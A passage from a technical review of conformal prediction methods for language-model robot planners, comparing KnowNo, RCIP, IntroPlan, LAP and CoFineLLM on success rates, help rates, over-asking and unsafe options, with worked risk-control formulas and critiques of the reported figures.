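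The help rates may not be quite comparable, since each decision by the central planner covers both robots. But even doubled, the S-ATLAS rates are well below the central planner's.

A central planner could use less computation by having the language model propose four joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot. With GPT-3.5, at least one proposal was valid in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for up to ten proposals barely helped a team of three.

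S-ATLAS also lets an uncertain robot have the team choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help, but this weakens the guarantee. In five missions with three robots, choosing again removed the uncertainty twice. Wang and colleagues argue that coverage still holds because the calibration sequences also vary the order. However, the team stops at the first order that gives every robot a single action, which favours confident plans, including wrong ones. With one retry, a 10% error level guarantees only that the error rate is at most 20%. The success rates above come from runs without retries.

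### A limit on unsafe acts

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalises conformal prediction to limit the average of any bounded loss, provided that more caution never increases the loss. An engineer can use this method to limit harm directly, for example by setting the loss to 1 if the robot does something unsafe without asking and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the robot acts alone only if the score is at or below some cut-off. The engineer counts the unsafe acts that each cut-off would have allowed in $n$ labelled scenarios, then picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

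$$\frac{\text{number of unsafe acts} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate. With 400 scenarios and a limit of 2%, the numerator can be at most 8.02, so the rule allows seven unsafe acts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Risk cut-off | Robot acts alone | Unsafe acts | (Unsafe acts + 1)/401 | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 1 | 0.5% | Yes |
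| 0.10 | 220 | 4 | 1.2% | Yes |
| 0.20 | 290 | 7 | 1.995% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 340 | 12 | 3.2% | No |

The robot would use 0.20. To see why the rule works, imagine an engineer who could also see the new scenario and chose the highest cut-off at which at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ scenarios led to an unsafe act. Under exchangeability, the new scenario is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its chance of an unsafe act is at most $\alpha$. The real engineer cannot see the new scenario, so they count it as unsafe by adding 1 to the number of unsafe acts. Their cut-off is therefore never higher than the imagined engineer's, and since lowering the cut-off cannot add unsafe acts, the chance of one is still at most $\alpha$.

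If the loss instead measures whether the prediction set misses the correct action, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 examples and a 10% limit, it allows one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

KnowNo's confidence threshold does not satisfy the condition about caution. At a low threshold, both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks. A higher threshold might remove the plastic bowl, so the robot microwaves the metal one. At a still higher threshold, the set is empty and the robot stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise and fall like this, the true rate can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the engineer chose. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at any more cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a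 form of stability, and that the condition about caution is one way to secure it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem when the engineer adjusts how a system chooses its actions.

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the rule for unsafe acts to software agents that operate a phone. They say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent did not carry out alone. In the table above, for example, seven unsafe acts are 1.75% of all 400 scenarios but 2.4% of the 290 in which the robot acted alone. *CRC-Router* (2026) applies risk control to medical findings and defines its risk more carefully, as the probability that a finding is both accepted and wrong.

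Setting a limit on harm also does not necessarily reduce it, because the rule picks the least cautious setting that stays within the limit. On 150 harmful phone tasks, the harm rate was 4.37% with CORA and 3.58% with the unguarded AutoGLM agent. However, CORA raised the share of tasks handled correctly from 44.4% to 79.8%. The tasks came from outside the calibration data, so the guarantee did not strictly apply.

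Guaranteeing that a harm is rare requires many examples. Even with no unsafe acts in $n$ examples, the left-hand side of the rule is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 examples. With exactly 999, the rule allows no unsafe acts among them, and with fewer, the robot has to ask every time.

Even that guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a stricter rule for a system that is already fixed. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The bound is 5.8% after 50 such trials, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Most of those trials may provide little evidence about safety. If one scenario in a hundred gives the robot an opportunity to do harm, 999 scenarios contain about ten such opportunities. Adding stove scenarios would supply more, but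 the calibration set would no longer resemble what the robot encounters in use.

### Limiting errors and questions together

A useful guarantee should limit questions as well as errors. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) present RCIP, a method that simultaneously limits how often the prediction set misses the best action and how often the robot asks for help.

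In RCIP, a model gives a confidence score to each intent the person might have, and a planner works out the best action for each intent. If two intents lead to the same action, RCIP adds their scores together. For example, if "vegetables" and "produce" go in the same bin, a robot that cannot tell which one the person is sorting does not need to ask.

The engineer then tries many settings on the calibration set. Each setting combines a confidence threshold with a temperature, a number that makes the model's scores more even or more extreme. Lidard and colleagues used 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures, or 10,000 combinations. For each setting, a statistical test calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the true rate were above the limit. A setting passes only if this likelihood is very low for both rates. With so many settings, some could pass by luck, so the procedure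 tests them in a fixed order and at a stricter level, which keeps the chance that any bad setting passes to 1%. The user can choose any setting that passes.

Sometimes no setting meets both the limit on missed actions and the limit on how often the robot asks for help. In a simulated hallway task, tightening the limit on missed actions left fewer settings with a low help rate, and eventually none. When this happens, the remedy is a better model or a looser limit.

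The second limit, on the help rate, is looser in tasks with several steps. After a wrong action, the robot is in a situation that calibration did not cover and may ask for help more often than expected. The bound on the help rate is therefore the sum of the two limits. To guarantee that the robot asks for help in at most 40% of tasks while allowing 15% missed actions, the engineer has to calibrate the help rate to 25%.

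Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo at the same coverage target, using 400 calibration scenarios for each task.

| Task | Target | RCIP: plan success | RCIP: help rate | KnowNo: plan success | KnowNo: help rate | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway navigation (simulated) | 85% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Following a person at home (simulated) | 85% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
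| Sorting objects (one robot arm) | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Sorting objects (two robot arms) | 75% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

The simulated savings look large but are hard to interpret. In the hallway, RCIP raised success by 27 points over a robot that never asked, while asking in 27% of tasks. Questions could explain that whole gain only if every one of them prevented a failure. In the home simulation, success rose by 25 points with a help rate of zero, so questions cannot explain the gain. The savings on physical robots were smaller and more believable, at 11 and 8 points, and those robots still asked for help in most tasks.

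RCIP can in principle take further limits, including one on unsafe acts, though these experiments covered only limits on missed actions and on questions. Its tests would need even more data for rare harms. To certify that a single setting leads to unsafe acts in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios, with a 1% chance of error, the engineer would need about 4,600 scenarios without one unsafe act.

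## Planner experiments with simulated users: success, over-asking and unsafe options

The proofs assume a user who always answers correctly, and the first experiments simulated such a user. Each scenario paired a goal, such as putting the Coke in the top drawer, with an instruction that might leave out part of the goal, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer please." When the robot asked for help, the simulated user answered according to the goal.

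### Vague words on a tabletop

In 2023, Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls in blue, green and yellow. They made clear instructions vague in one of three ways. They set a target of 85% success and ran 200 trials of each method in each setting.

| What is vague | Example | KnowNo's help rate | Average size of prediction set |
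|---|---|---|---|
| Names and colours | Calling a bowl a "receptacle" | 18% | 1.18 |
| Number | "Put some blocks in the green bowl" | 79% | 2.17 |
| Position | "Put the yellow block next to the green bowl" | 69% | 2.23 |

An unusual name often still fits only one object, so the robot rarely had to ask. In the position setting, every instruction fits at least two positions, yet the robot acted without asking on 31% of these instructions. If each fitting position is equally likely to be the intended one, those guesses are right at most half the time, and the wrong ones would use up the whole 15% allowance for failure. A robot can therefore meet its target while guessing at instructions that no one could interpret with confidence.

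Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler rules:

- No Help always carries out the action with the highest score.
- Binary has the model name one action and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain".
- Prompt Set has the model list every option that could be right.
- Simple Set adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes the target.
- Ensemble Set does the same, but takes its scores from 20 runs with different examples in the prompt.

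Simple Set is the method most similar to KnowNo because it uses the same letter scores. Suppose the best candidate has a confidence of 0.80 and the next 0.10. With an 85% target, Simple Set includes both so that their combined confidence passes 0.85, and the robot asks. KnowNo compares each candidate with a calibrated threshold, and if that threshold were 0.30, the robot would act alone. Simple Set also treats the raw scores as accurate probabilities, so its actual success rate can be far from the one the user requested.

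Across the three settings, KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to 85%. At equal success rates, it asked for help up to 24% less often than Simple Set, and the advantage grew as the instructions became vaguer. Binary did well at some success levels, but it doesn't let the user choose the level or show them a list of options. Prompt Set did worst, with only 35% success when positions were vague.

Ensemble Set was a stronger competitor, and at lower targets it combined high success with few questions. But it needs 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 runs picked the correct option. That option then has a score of zero, so a threshold low enough to include it would include every other option too.

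### A sorting arm and a kitchen robot

Ren and colleagues then ran experiments on physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates, one for things a fictional person liked and one for things they disliked. The person had fixed opinions on 28 toys. The prompt included ten of these opinions, and the planner had to infer the rest or ask. A rule such as "likes healthy food" would not have been fully reliable, because the dislikes listed in the prompt included a peach.

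The second robot worked in an office kitchen, where it fetched items, put them in drawers and threw things away. Some instructions were clear and others had several acceptable answers. The tasks also included hazards, such as a metal bowl near a microwave, and sentences in which the robot had to work out what "it" meant. For example, a user might mention an apple and a bottle of water, then say "it is rotten" and ask the robot to dispose of it.

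| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting arm, No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot, No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

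To compare help rates at equal success, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set in simulation until it made as many planning errors as KnowNo. For the sorting arm, they had to set a nominal target of 58% to get 76% in practice. With a nominal target of 75%, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87% of steps.

Some correct plans did not lead to completed tasks because of errors in the robots' movements, which the guarantee does not cover. In 50 trials with KnowNo, the sorting arm had 38 correct plans and completed 37, failing once to pick up a toy. The kitchen robot's controller was less reliable, succeeding about 86% of the time. Completing 85% of kitchen tasks would have required correct plans almost 99% of the time, or a better controller.

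In the table's kitchen results, asking 67 questions per 100 tasks raised correct plans from 62% to 87%. About 25 of those questions prevented a mistake, and in the other 42 the model's first choice would have been right anyway. Some of those 42 were still worth asking, because a robot that guesses between two drawers is right half the time by luck. The sorting arm asked for help in 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times for every three toys if each toy takes one decision. Since there are only two plates, telling the robot which one to use is most of the mental work of sorting.

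One kitchen scenario shows how a lucky guess can count as a success. The counter held a Sprite and a Coke, there were two drawers, and the instruction was to put "the soda" in "the drawer". KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot would not have asked for help. The simulated user happened to want that option. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards the top drawer.

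In a smaller experiment, two arms shared a table, and each instruction left out something the robot needed to know, such as which arm to use. With an 85% target, 84% of plans were right and the robots asked for help in 92% of cases. In ten trials, the physical robots succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning, without the robot, using other language models. With GPT-3.5, the letter bias led to more questions. With a version of PaLM 2 that had extra training in following instructions, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86. The help rate stayed at 67% because the reduction came mainly from sets of three and four options.

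### Explanations before scores

Calibration makes up for poor scores by having the robot ask more questions, so better scores should mean fewer questions. Liang and colleagues tried to improve the scores with IntroPlan, a planner that consults a library of worked examples before it chooses. They built the library in three steps.

1. For each example instruction, a person marks which candidate actions are valid.
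2. The language model receives these answers and writes an explanation of why they are right, for instance that a plastic tray would melt in the oven.
3. The software stores the explanation with an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions closest in meaning and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then writes candidate actions and reasons about each one. In the direct version of IntroPlan, the model names the valid options. In the conformal version, the software reads the model's confidence in each option's letter, as KnowNo does, and applies a calibrated threshold.

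The coverage proof still applies to the conformal version as long as calibration scenarios go through the same retrieval and reasoning as new ones, and the library is separate from the calibration set. Without that separation, each calibration instruction would retrieve its own answer and look easier than a new instruction, and the resulting threshold would exclude too many correct actions. Liang and colleagues used 400 tasks for the library and 400 for calibration, although a library of 100 to 200 worked about as well.

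Giving the model the right answers in step 2 seems to matter. Another method, Retrieval-Q-CoT, also looks up similar examples, but its model writes the explanations without seeing the answers, and some of the explanations are wrong. On kitchen tasks with added safety hazards, Retrieval-Q-CoT succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 91% for the direct version of IntroPlan. With GPT-4, the rates were 88% and 96.5%. IntroPlan's extra text roughly doubles the cost, from $4.80 with KnowNo to $9.80 in one series of GPT-4 tests.

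### Measuring the quality of a question

Liang and colleagues argue that success and help rates are not enough to judge such a planner. Suppose someone asks for "that soda" and the prediction set contains the Coke, the Sprite and an apple. The robot rightly asks, and the set includes what the person wants, so both measures look fine even though the apple has no place in the question. A low help rate can also mislead, because a good robot should ask whenever the instruction is ambiguous. Besides the over-stepping rate, which covers only the decisions the robot makes alone, they therefore added several measures:

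- The over-asking rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks.

- The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the prediction set contains every valid action and nothing else.
- Two contamination rates give the share of sets that contain an option contrary to the instruction, and the share that contain an unsafe one.

They then re-tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards. Both conformal methods had an 85% target.

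| | KnowNo | Prompt Set | IntroPlan, conformal | IntroPlan, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-asking | 51.3% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-stepping | 35.3% | 36.2% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exact sets | 37.5% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Sets with an option contrary to the instruction | 51.0% | 11.5% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
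| Sets with an unsafe option | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe action chosen without asking | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo and the conformal version of IntroPlan have similar success rates, as one would expect from two methods calibrated to the same target. But KnowNo asked for help on about half of the instructions that needed no question, while IntroPlan did so on about one in sixteen. The exact over-asking rates are somewhat uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The rates fit a total of 78 unambiguous tasks, but the direct version asked in 135 of the 200 tasks and reportedly never over-asked. If so, all 135 were ambiguous, and at most 65 tasks were unambiguous.

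Prompt Set did much better here than in 2023. With PaLM 2 it was the worst method on the simulated table, but with GPT-4 it came within two points of KnowNo's success rate and hardly ever over-asked. A stronger model can apparently do much of the work of deciding when to ask from a prompt. Prompt Set still over-stepped about 27 times, compared with about 16 for KnowNo, and it chose an unsafe action without asking five times, compared with twice for KnowNo.

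With the weaker GPT-3.5, reasoning reduced the number of questions even more. KnowNo asked for help in 94% of the tasks and the conformal version of IntroPlan in 71.5%, and both had success rates of about 85%.

### Errors the robot makes alone

A robot's record when it acts alone can be much worse than its overall success rate. In Liang and colleagues' kitchen tasks without the added hazards, KnowNo with GPT-4 succeeded 83% of the time. It asked for help in 144 of 200 tasks and acted alone in the other 56. It over-stepped in 21 of those 56 (37.5%), whereas the overall failure rate of 17% would have meant about ten errors.

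Some of the 21 over-steps were probably lucky guesses. Liang and colleagues' formula counts cases where the robot is certain but wrong, but their description also mentions "over-confident" choices, such as picking one of two suitable drawers without asking. The results suggest that the count includes these choices even when they turn out well. Auto-CoT, another planner in the same test, over-stepped about 11 times but failed only 6 of the 200 tasks, so at least five of its over-steps must have matched what the user wanted.

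KnowNo failed in 34 tasks. Even if all 21 over-steps were failures, the robot asked for help in the other 13 failed tasks but did not offer the right action. At least 9% of its questions therefore had no correct option.

On the same tasks, the conformal version of IntroPlan acted alone 79 times and over-stepped in 20 of them, a rate of 25.3%. That rate was much lower than KnowNo's, but the number of over-steps was almost the same. The tasks with added hazards show the same pattern, with about 16 over-steps in 45 decisions for KnowNo and 16 in 74 for IntroPlan. IntroPlan spared the user many needless questions, but given the same 200 instructions, the two robots would make about the same number of mistakes without asking.

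*DROM* (2026) had a related problem with a small text classifier that uses conformal prediction to match requests to the robot's skills. If the prediction set contains exactly one skill, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the request goes to a language model. The tests used 750 requests for a single skill, 50 for longer tasks that need several skills, and 100 that the robot could not do. Every impossible request correctly produced an empty set. But 20% of the longer tasks produced a set with exactly one skill, so the system treated them as clear and never passed them to the language model. The longer tasks were only one in eighteen requests, so these errors would have little effect on an average over all requests.

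### Unsafe options in the question

Asking for help is a weak safeguard if the robot's options include a dangerous one. Liang and colleagues assembled a separate test of safety-critical tasks. In some, the instruction is ambiguous but only one choice is safe, such as "place the tray in the oven" when there is a metal tray and a plastic one. In others, several choices are safe, such as a glass tray and a metal tray for baking cookies. The rest are clear but dangerous instructions, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

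| | Success | Help rate | Sets with an unsafe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83% | 78% | 64% |
| Prompt Set | 55% | 43% | 31% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 55% | 37% | 40% |
| IntroPlan, direct | 93% | 72% | 6% |

KnowNo's success rate was close to its 85% target, but 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option. The robot asked for help in 78% of tasks. Even if every set in the other 22% contained an unsafe option, the robot still offered the user one in at least 42% of tasks, which is more than half of the tasks where it asked.

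The two figures are compatible because coverage only requires the set to include the intended action, whatever else it contains. Prompt Set and Retrieval-Q-CoT offered fewer unsafe options but left out the intended action in almost half the tasks, so they were not safer in any useful sense.

IntroPlan's direct version did well on both measures, probably because its model's reasoning covers melting plastic and sparking metal before it lists the options. Liang and colleagues give no figures for the conformal version on this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after calibration.

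### Users who never slip

A simulated user never picks the plastic tray by mistake. If real people chose the unsafe option in one of every twenty questions that offered it, KnowNo would carry out at least two unsafe actions per 100 safety-critical tasks, in addition to those it chose without asking. None of the success rates above would account for these additional unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues do not simulate users' answers.

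Perfect answers match the assumption in the proof, so they can be used to check whether the calibration works. This check is easy to pass because Ren and colleagues drew the calibration and test scenarios from the same templates. That makes the scenarios exchangeable by design, so a success rate near the target is expected from the theorem. The help rates, over-steps and unsafe options are more informative about the planners, because the theorem does not determine them.

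The experiments also don't test the wording of the question. KnowNo outputs a list of actions, which Ren and colleagues turn into a natural question with simple rules or another prompt. For example, "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" can become "Do you like peanut butter or not?" The experiments treat the answer as correct no matter how clear the question is.

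The scenarios simplify what people want and how they ask for it. When a simulated user says "the drawer", the intended drawer is equally likely to be the top or the middle one. Most real households keep drinks in the same place, so a robot that knows its users could ask once and remember, and may need help less often than in these experiments. The instructions may also be phrased unnaturally. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) rated the naturalness of instructions used with several planners on a scale from 1 to 10. IntroPlan's instructions scored between 3.2 and 6.0, while those written for the paper's own planner averaged above 6. The comparison favours the paper's own data, but stilted test instructions would weaken any claim about ordinary speech.

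### Why the uncalibrated version did better

The direct version of IntroPlan beat the conformal version on every measure of quality in the GPT-4 results table. It asked for help slightly more often, but it asked about the instructions that needed clarification.

Calibrating an accurate planner for only 85% success makes it discard some correct actions. Comparing a conformal planner with an 85% target to a direct planner that succeeds 96.5% of the time therefore makes calibration look more harmful than it is. A fairer test would set the conformal target near 96% and compare how often each planner asks for help. Liang and colleagues varied the target and found that IntroPlan overstepped less as it rose, but they still describe the gap between the conformal and direct versions as significant and name it as a limitation.

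The second reason is that the two versions require different outputs from the model. The conformal version needs one letter, so valid options compete for the same probability. If the Coke and the Sprite are both possible, even a slight bias toward the Coke may give it 0.90 and the Sprite 0.05. A single threshold low enough to keep the Sprite would then admit many bad options in other scenarios. In the direct version, the model can write "Coke and Sprite", so its reasoning can determine how many options it lists. This would explain why 93% of the direct version's sets were exactly right, compared with only 58% of the conformal version's.

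The direct version lacks the coverage theorem's guarantee. If its success rate had been 70%, nothing in the method would have shown this to a user, and no setting raises the rate to 99%. With GPT-3.5, Auto-CoT, which also predicts directly, succeeded in only 44% of the tasks with added hazards, while both conformal methods stayed at about 85%.

Labelled examples can nevertheless provide assurance about a direct planner once it is no longer being changed. IntroPlan's direct version failed in 7 of 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from one source, and nobody chose the planner for its score on them, its true failure rate is below about 6.5% with 95% confidence. This is a stronger statement than the 85% success rate targeted with both conformal planners, and it relies on much the same assumptions about where new tasks come from. Calibration adds the ability to choose the success rate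 in advance, even with a poor planner. For a planner that already exceeds the required rate, an ordinary test on fresh examples may be enough.

### Re-tests with other models

Other groups have since re-run parts of these experiments, with mixed results. Ivanova and colleagues repeated KnowNo on its original 300 kitchen tasks, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and a target success rate of 80%. It succeeded in 79% of the tasks and asked for help in either 80% or 85%, as they report both figures. The success rate is close to the target, and the help rate is close to the 86% that Ren and colleagues found with an earlier GPT-3.5.

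The results were quite different on AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues' own collection of kitchen instructions. AmbiK pairs each ambiguous instruction with a clear one that differs by a few words, such as "a mug" and "a ceramic mug". Its scenes contain about 23 objects on average, while KnowNo's kitchen scenes have three or four. After calibration on 100 examples with the same 80% target, KnowNo never asked for help with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With Llama-3-8B it asked about half the time, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. For clear instructions, KnowNo's prediction sets contained 28% of the expected keywords with GPT-3.5 and 9% with GPT-4, and the shares were lower for ambiguous instructions.

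Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfident models, which put almost all their probability on one letter. That could explain the missing questions but not such low coverage, because calibration compensates for overconfidence when the calibration and test examples are alike and correctness is judged by the same rule in both. The keyword scoring is a more likely cause. The No Help method scored zero with every model, while Binary, which also has the model name a single action, reached 69% on clear instructions with GPT-4. The results are good evidence that letter scores separate AmbiK's pairs poorly, but weak evidence that the guarantee itself failed.

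A newer language model helps only somewhat. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, used Llama-3.3-70B on KnowNo's kitchen tasks. They measured whether plans with higher confidence succeeded more often, rather than building prediction sets. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that confidence ordered the plans perfectly by success, and 0 that it had no relation to success. The probability of KnowNo's top letter had a correlation of 0.336, the highest of the eight existing methods they tried. IntroPlan's was 0.030, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yin and colleagues suggest that IntroPlan succeeded too often to leave much to rank. Its plans may therefore have been good, but its confidence gave little help in identifying the few that would fail.

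In the same test, asking the model whether the instruction specified one object and one place gave a correlation of 0.433, higher than KnowNo's letter score. Yin and colleagues' method reached 0.466 by combining this question with small neural networks trained to predict success and recognise unfamiliar tasks. The networks need training data for each set of tasks, and their output must still be calibrated before it can support a success rate.

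Without a calibrated rule, how often a robot asks for help depends heavily on the model. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) gave several models the option to ask for help in seven manipulation tasks, with 100 episodes of each. GPT-4o asked in 26.7% of episodes, Qwen 72B in 14.3%, GPT-4o mini in 1.9% and Qwen 7B never. Asking did not always help. In one attempt to put away a knife, GPT-4o asked seven times between failed movements and still did not finish.

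*ResponsibleRobotBench* also shows a problem with comparing robots that can ask for help with robots that cannot. On electrical tasks, Qwen 7B's rate of safe success rose from 16% to 37% when its list of actions included asking for help, even though the model never asked. The extra option changed which other actions it took. It could therefore be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the user's answers in other experiments, including the comparison between KnowNo and Binary, whose prompts also differ.

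None of these re-tests runs the full KnowNo or IntroPlan procedure on a model released in 2026. Doing so would be difficult with many of the strongest 2026 models because their token probabilities are hidden.

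## Experiments in asking fewer questions

Calibration gives a good planner and a bad one the same coverage, but the robot with the bad planner asks more questions. Suppose two planners each choose among five candidates, with a 90% target. The first gives the correct action a confidence of at least 0.55 in 90% of calibration scenarios, so its threshold is about 0.55. Confidence scores add up to 1, so two candidates cannot both reach that threshold. This robot asks only when no candidate reaches it, which happens in at most about 10% of scenarios. The second planner gives the correct action at least 0.12 in 90% of scenarios. Its threshold is about 0.12, so all five candidates can pass, and the robot asks whenever more than one does. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports this pattern in language models, where better models reached the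 same coverage with smaller prediction sets.

To reduce the number of questions at the same coverage, an engineer therefore has to improve the scores by adding information to them, retraining the model, or changing the formula for the nonconformity score, as Wang and colleagues did for exam questions. None of these changes removes a real ambiguity, such as a choice between two plastic bowls.

### Ruling out impossible and unsafe actions

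A language model sometimes proposes an action with an object that is not there, especially if the user has mentioned it. Such a candidate can take confidence away from the correct action or add a pointless option to the question. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply the model's confidence in each action, $p^*(y)$, by an estimate $a(y)$ that the action is possible and safe:

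$$p(y) = p^*(y) \cdot a(y)$$

SayCan used a similar product, but it had to learn its estimates from training data. LAP obtains $a(y)$ without training, in one of three ways:

- It compares the action with the list of detected objects. The estimate is 1 if every object in the action is on the list and 0 otherwise.
- It averages the probabilities that an image model assigns to the objects in the action.
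- It asks the language model whether the action is possible and safe in this scene, and takes the probability of the answer "True".

In the earlier microwave example, the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.48 and the metal one 0.41. If their feasibility estimates were 0.95 and 0.05, multiplying confidence by feasibility would give 0.46 and 0.02. At the old threshold of 0.30, only the plastic bowl would remain, and the robot would go ahead without asking. An engineer would have to recalibrate the threshold first, because all the scores have changed.

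Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on KnowNo's tasks with GPT-4. In the kitchen, the best version multiplied the object-list estimate by the language model's own estimate. At a 70% success rate, it asked for help in 42% of tasks, compared with 63% for KnowNo's scores. On the simulated table, the object-list estimate alone reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at 60% success. The kitchen robot had no arm, so it drove to within a metre of the chosen object and a person put the object in its basket. The trials therefore tested choices and navigation but not grasping.

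Mullen and Manocha did not set these success rates in advance. They tried thresholds from almost 0 to 0.7 on the test tasks and plotted success against help rate. This is a fair way to compare two sets of scores, but it doesn't guarantee a success rate on new tasks. To get that guarantee, an engineer would have to calibrate LAP's scores with conformal prediction.

The safety results may also be inflated, because the prompt used to judge whether an action is safe includes a worked example in which putting a metal bowl in a microwave is unsafe, and the kitchen tasks include that hazard. Calibration could also suffer if the labels follow users' unsafe wishes. When a user wants the metal bowl in the microwave, that action is labelled correct, but LAP gives it a score near 0. If more than 10% of calibration scenarios were like this, a 90% target would push the threshold close to 0 and the robot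 would keep almost every candidate action. Labelling refusal as the correct response would avoid this.

LAP can also catch some perception errors. A vision-language model described the scene in 20 extra scenarios and listed nonexistent objects in four of them. The estimate based on image probabilities helped screen these out.

### Training a model to leave out rivals

Mullen and Manocha also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on simulated tasks, but help rates rose by 14% on average, mainly because the model did badly on kinds of vague wording that it had not seen in training. *CoFineLLM*, from November 2025, takes a different approach. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's confidence in the correct action without considering the threshold that will later decide whether the robot asks. CoFineLLM simulates calibration during training. At regular intervals, it calibrates the current model on a set of labelled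 missions to obtain a threshold $\delta = 1-q$, then trains the model to minimise this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{CP}}$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct action. It falls as that confidence rises. The second term is the average of

$$\psi(p_y,\delta)\,\max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta)$$

Here $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest confidence in any wrong action. The factor $\psi$ is close to 1 if the correct action is in the prediction set and close to 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the main experiment.

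Suppose the threshold is 0.30. If the correct action has a confidence of 0.50 and a rival has 0.41, the second term is about 0.11, and training lowers the rival's confidence towards the threshold. If the correct action has 0.20 and the rival has 0.60, the second term is close to zero, and the first term raises the correct action's confidence. The model therefore learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude others. An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, penalises large sets even when the correct action is missing. With that loss, the model learned nothing and the robot asked at every step. *CoFineLLM* attributes this to the starting model being confident and wrong, so small changes to its parameters hardly affected the loss.

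The experiments used BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world described in text. An agent moves among keys, balls, boxes and doors on a six-by-six floor and receives missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". At each step it can turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle. The planner was Gemma3-1B, a small Google model. There were 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. The table compares this planner with the same model fine-tuned on cross-entropy alone. The help rate is the share of steps on which the planner asked for help.

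| Target | Help rate: cross-entropy only | Help rate: CoFineLLM | Missions without a question: cross-entropy only | Missions without a question: CoFineLLM | Coverage: CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, since the original model asked for help at every step. At the 95% target used in training, the extra term removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. Its effect was smallest at the 96% target, where the robot asked the most questions and the term removed only 7% of them.

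Coverage was well above the target in every row, and the excess required many extra questions. Someone who needs 95% of missions to succeed could have used the 85% setting, where 97.0% succeeded. Moving from that setting to the 95% one makes the robot ask for help in about 42 more missions per 100, but fewer than two more succeed. The conformal guarantee does not cover using the 85% setting to meet a 95% requirement, but a test on new missions could support that choice. If 12 of 400 new missions failed, for example, the true failure rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence.

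Without ties, the theorem limits average coverage to at most 1/401 above the target, so the 12-point surplus must have another cause. The most likely one is that each calibration mission has only one labelled route to a ball, although several routes can be equally good. If the model ranks another good route higher, its low confidence in the labelled move lowers the threshold even though the mission would have succeeded. Scoring each calibration mission by its best valid action, as Ren and colleagues do, might avoid more questions than the new loss does.

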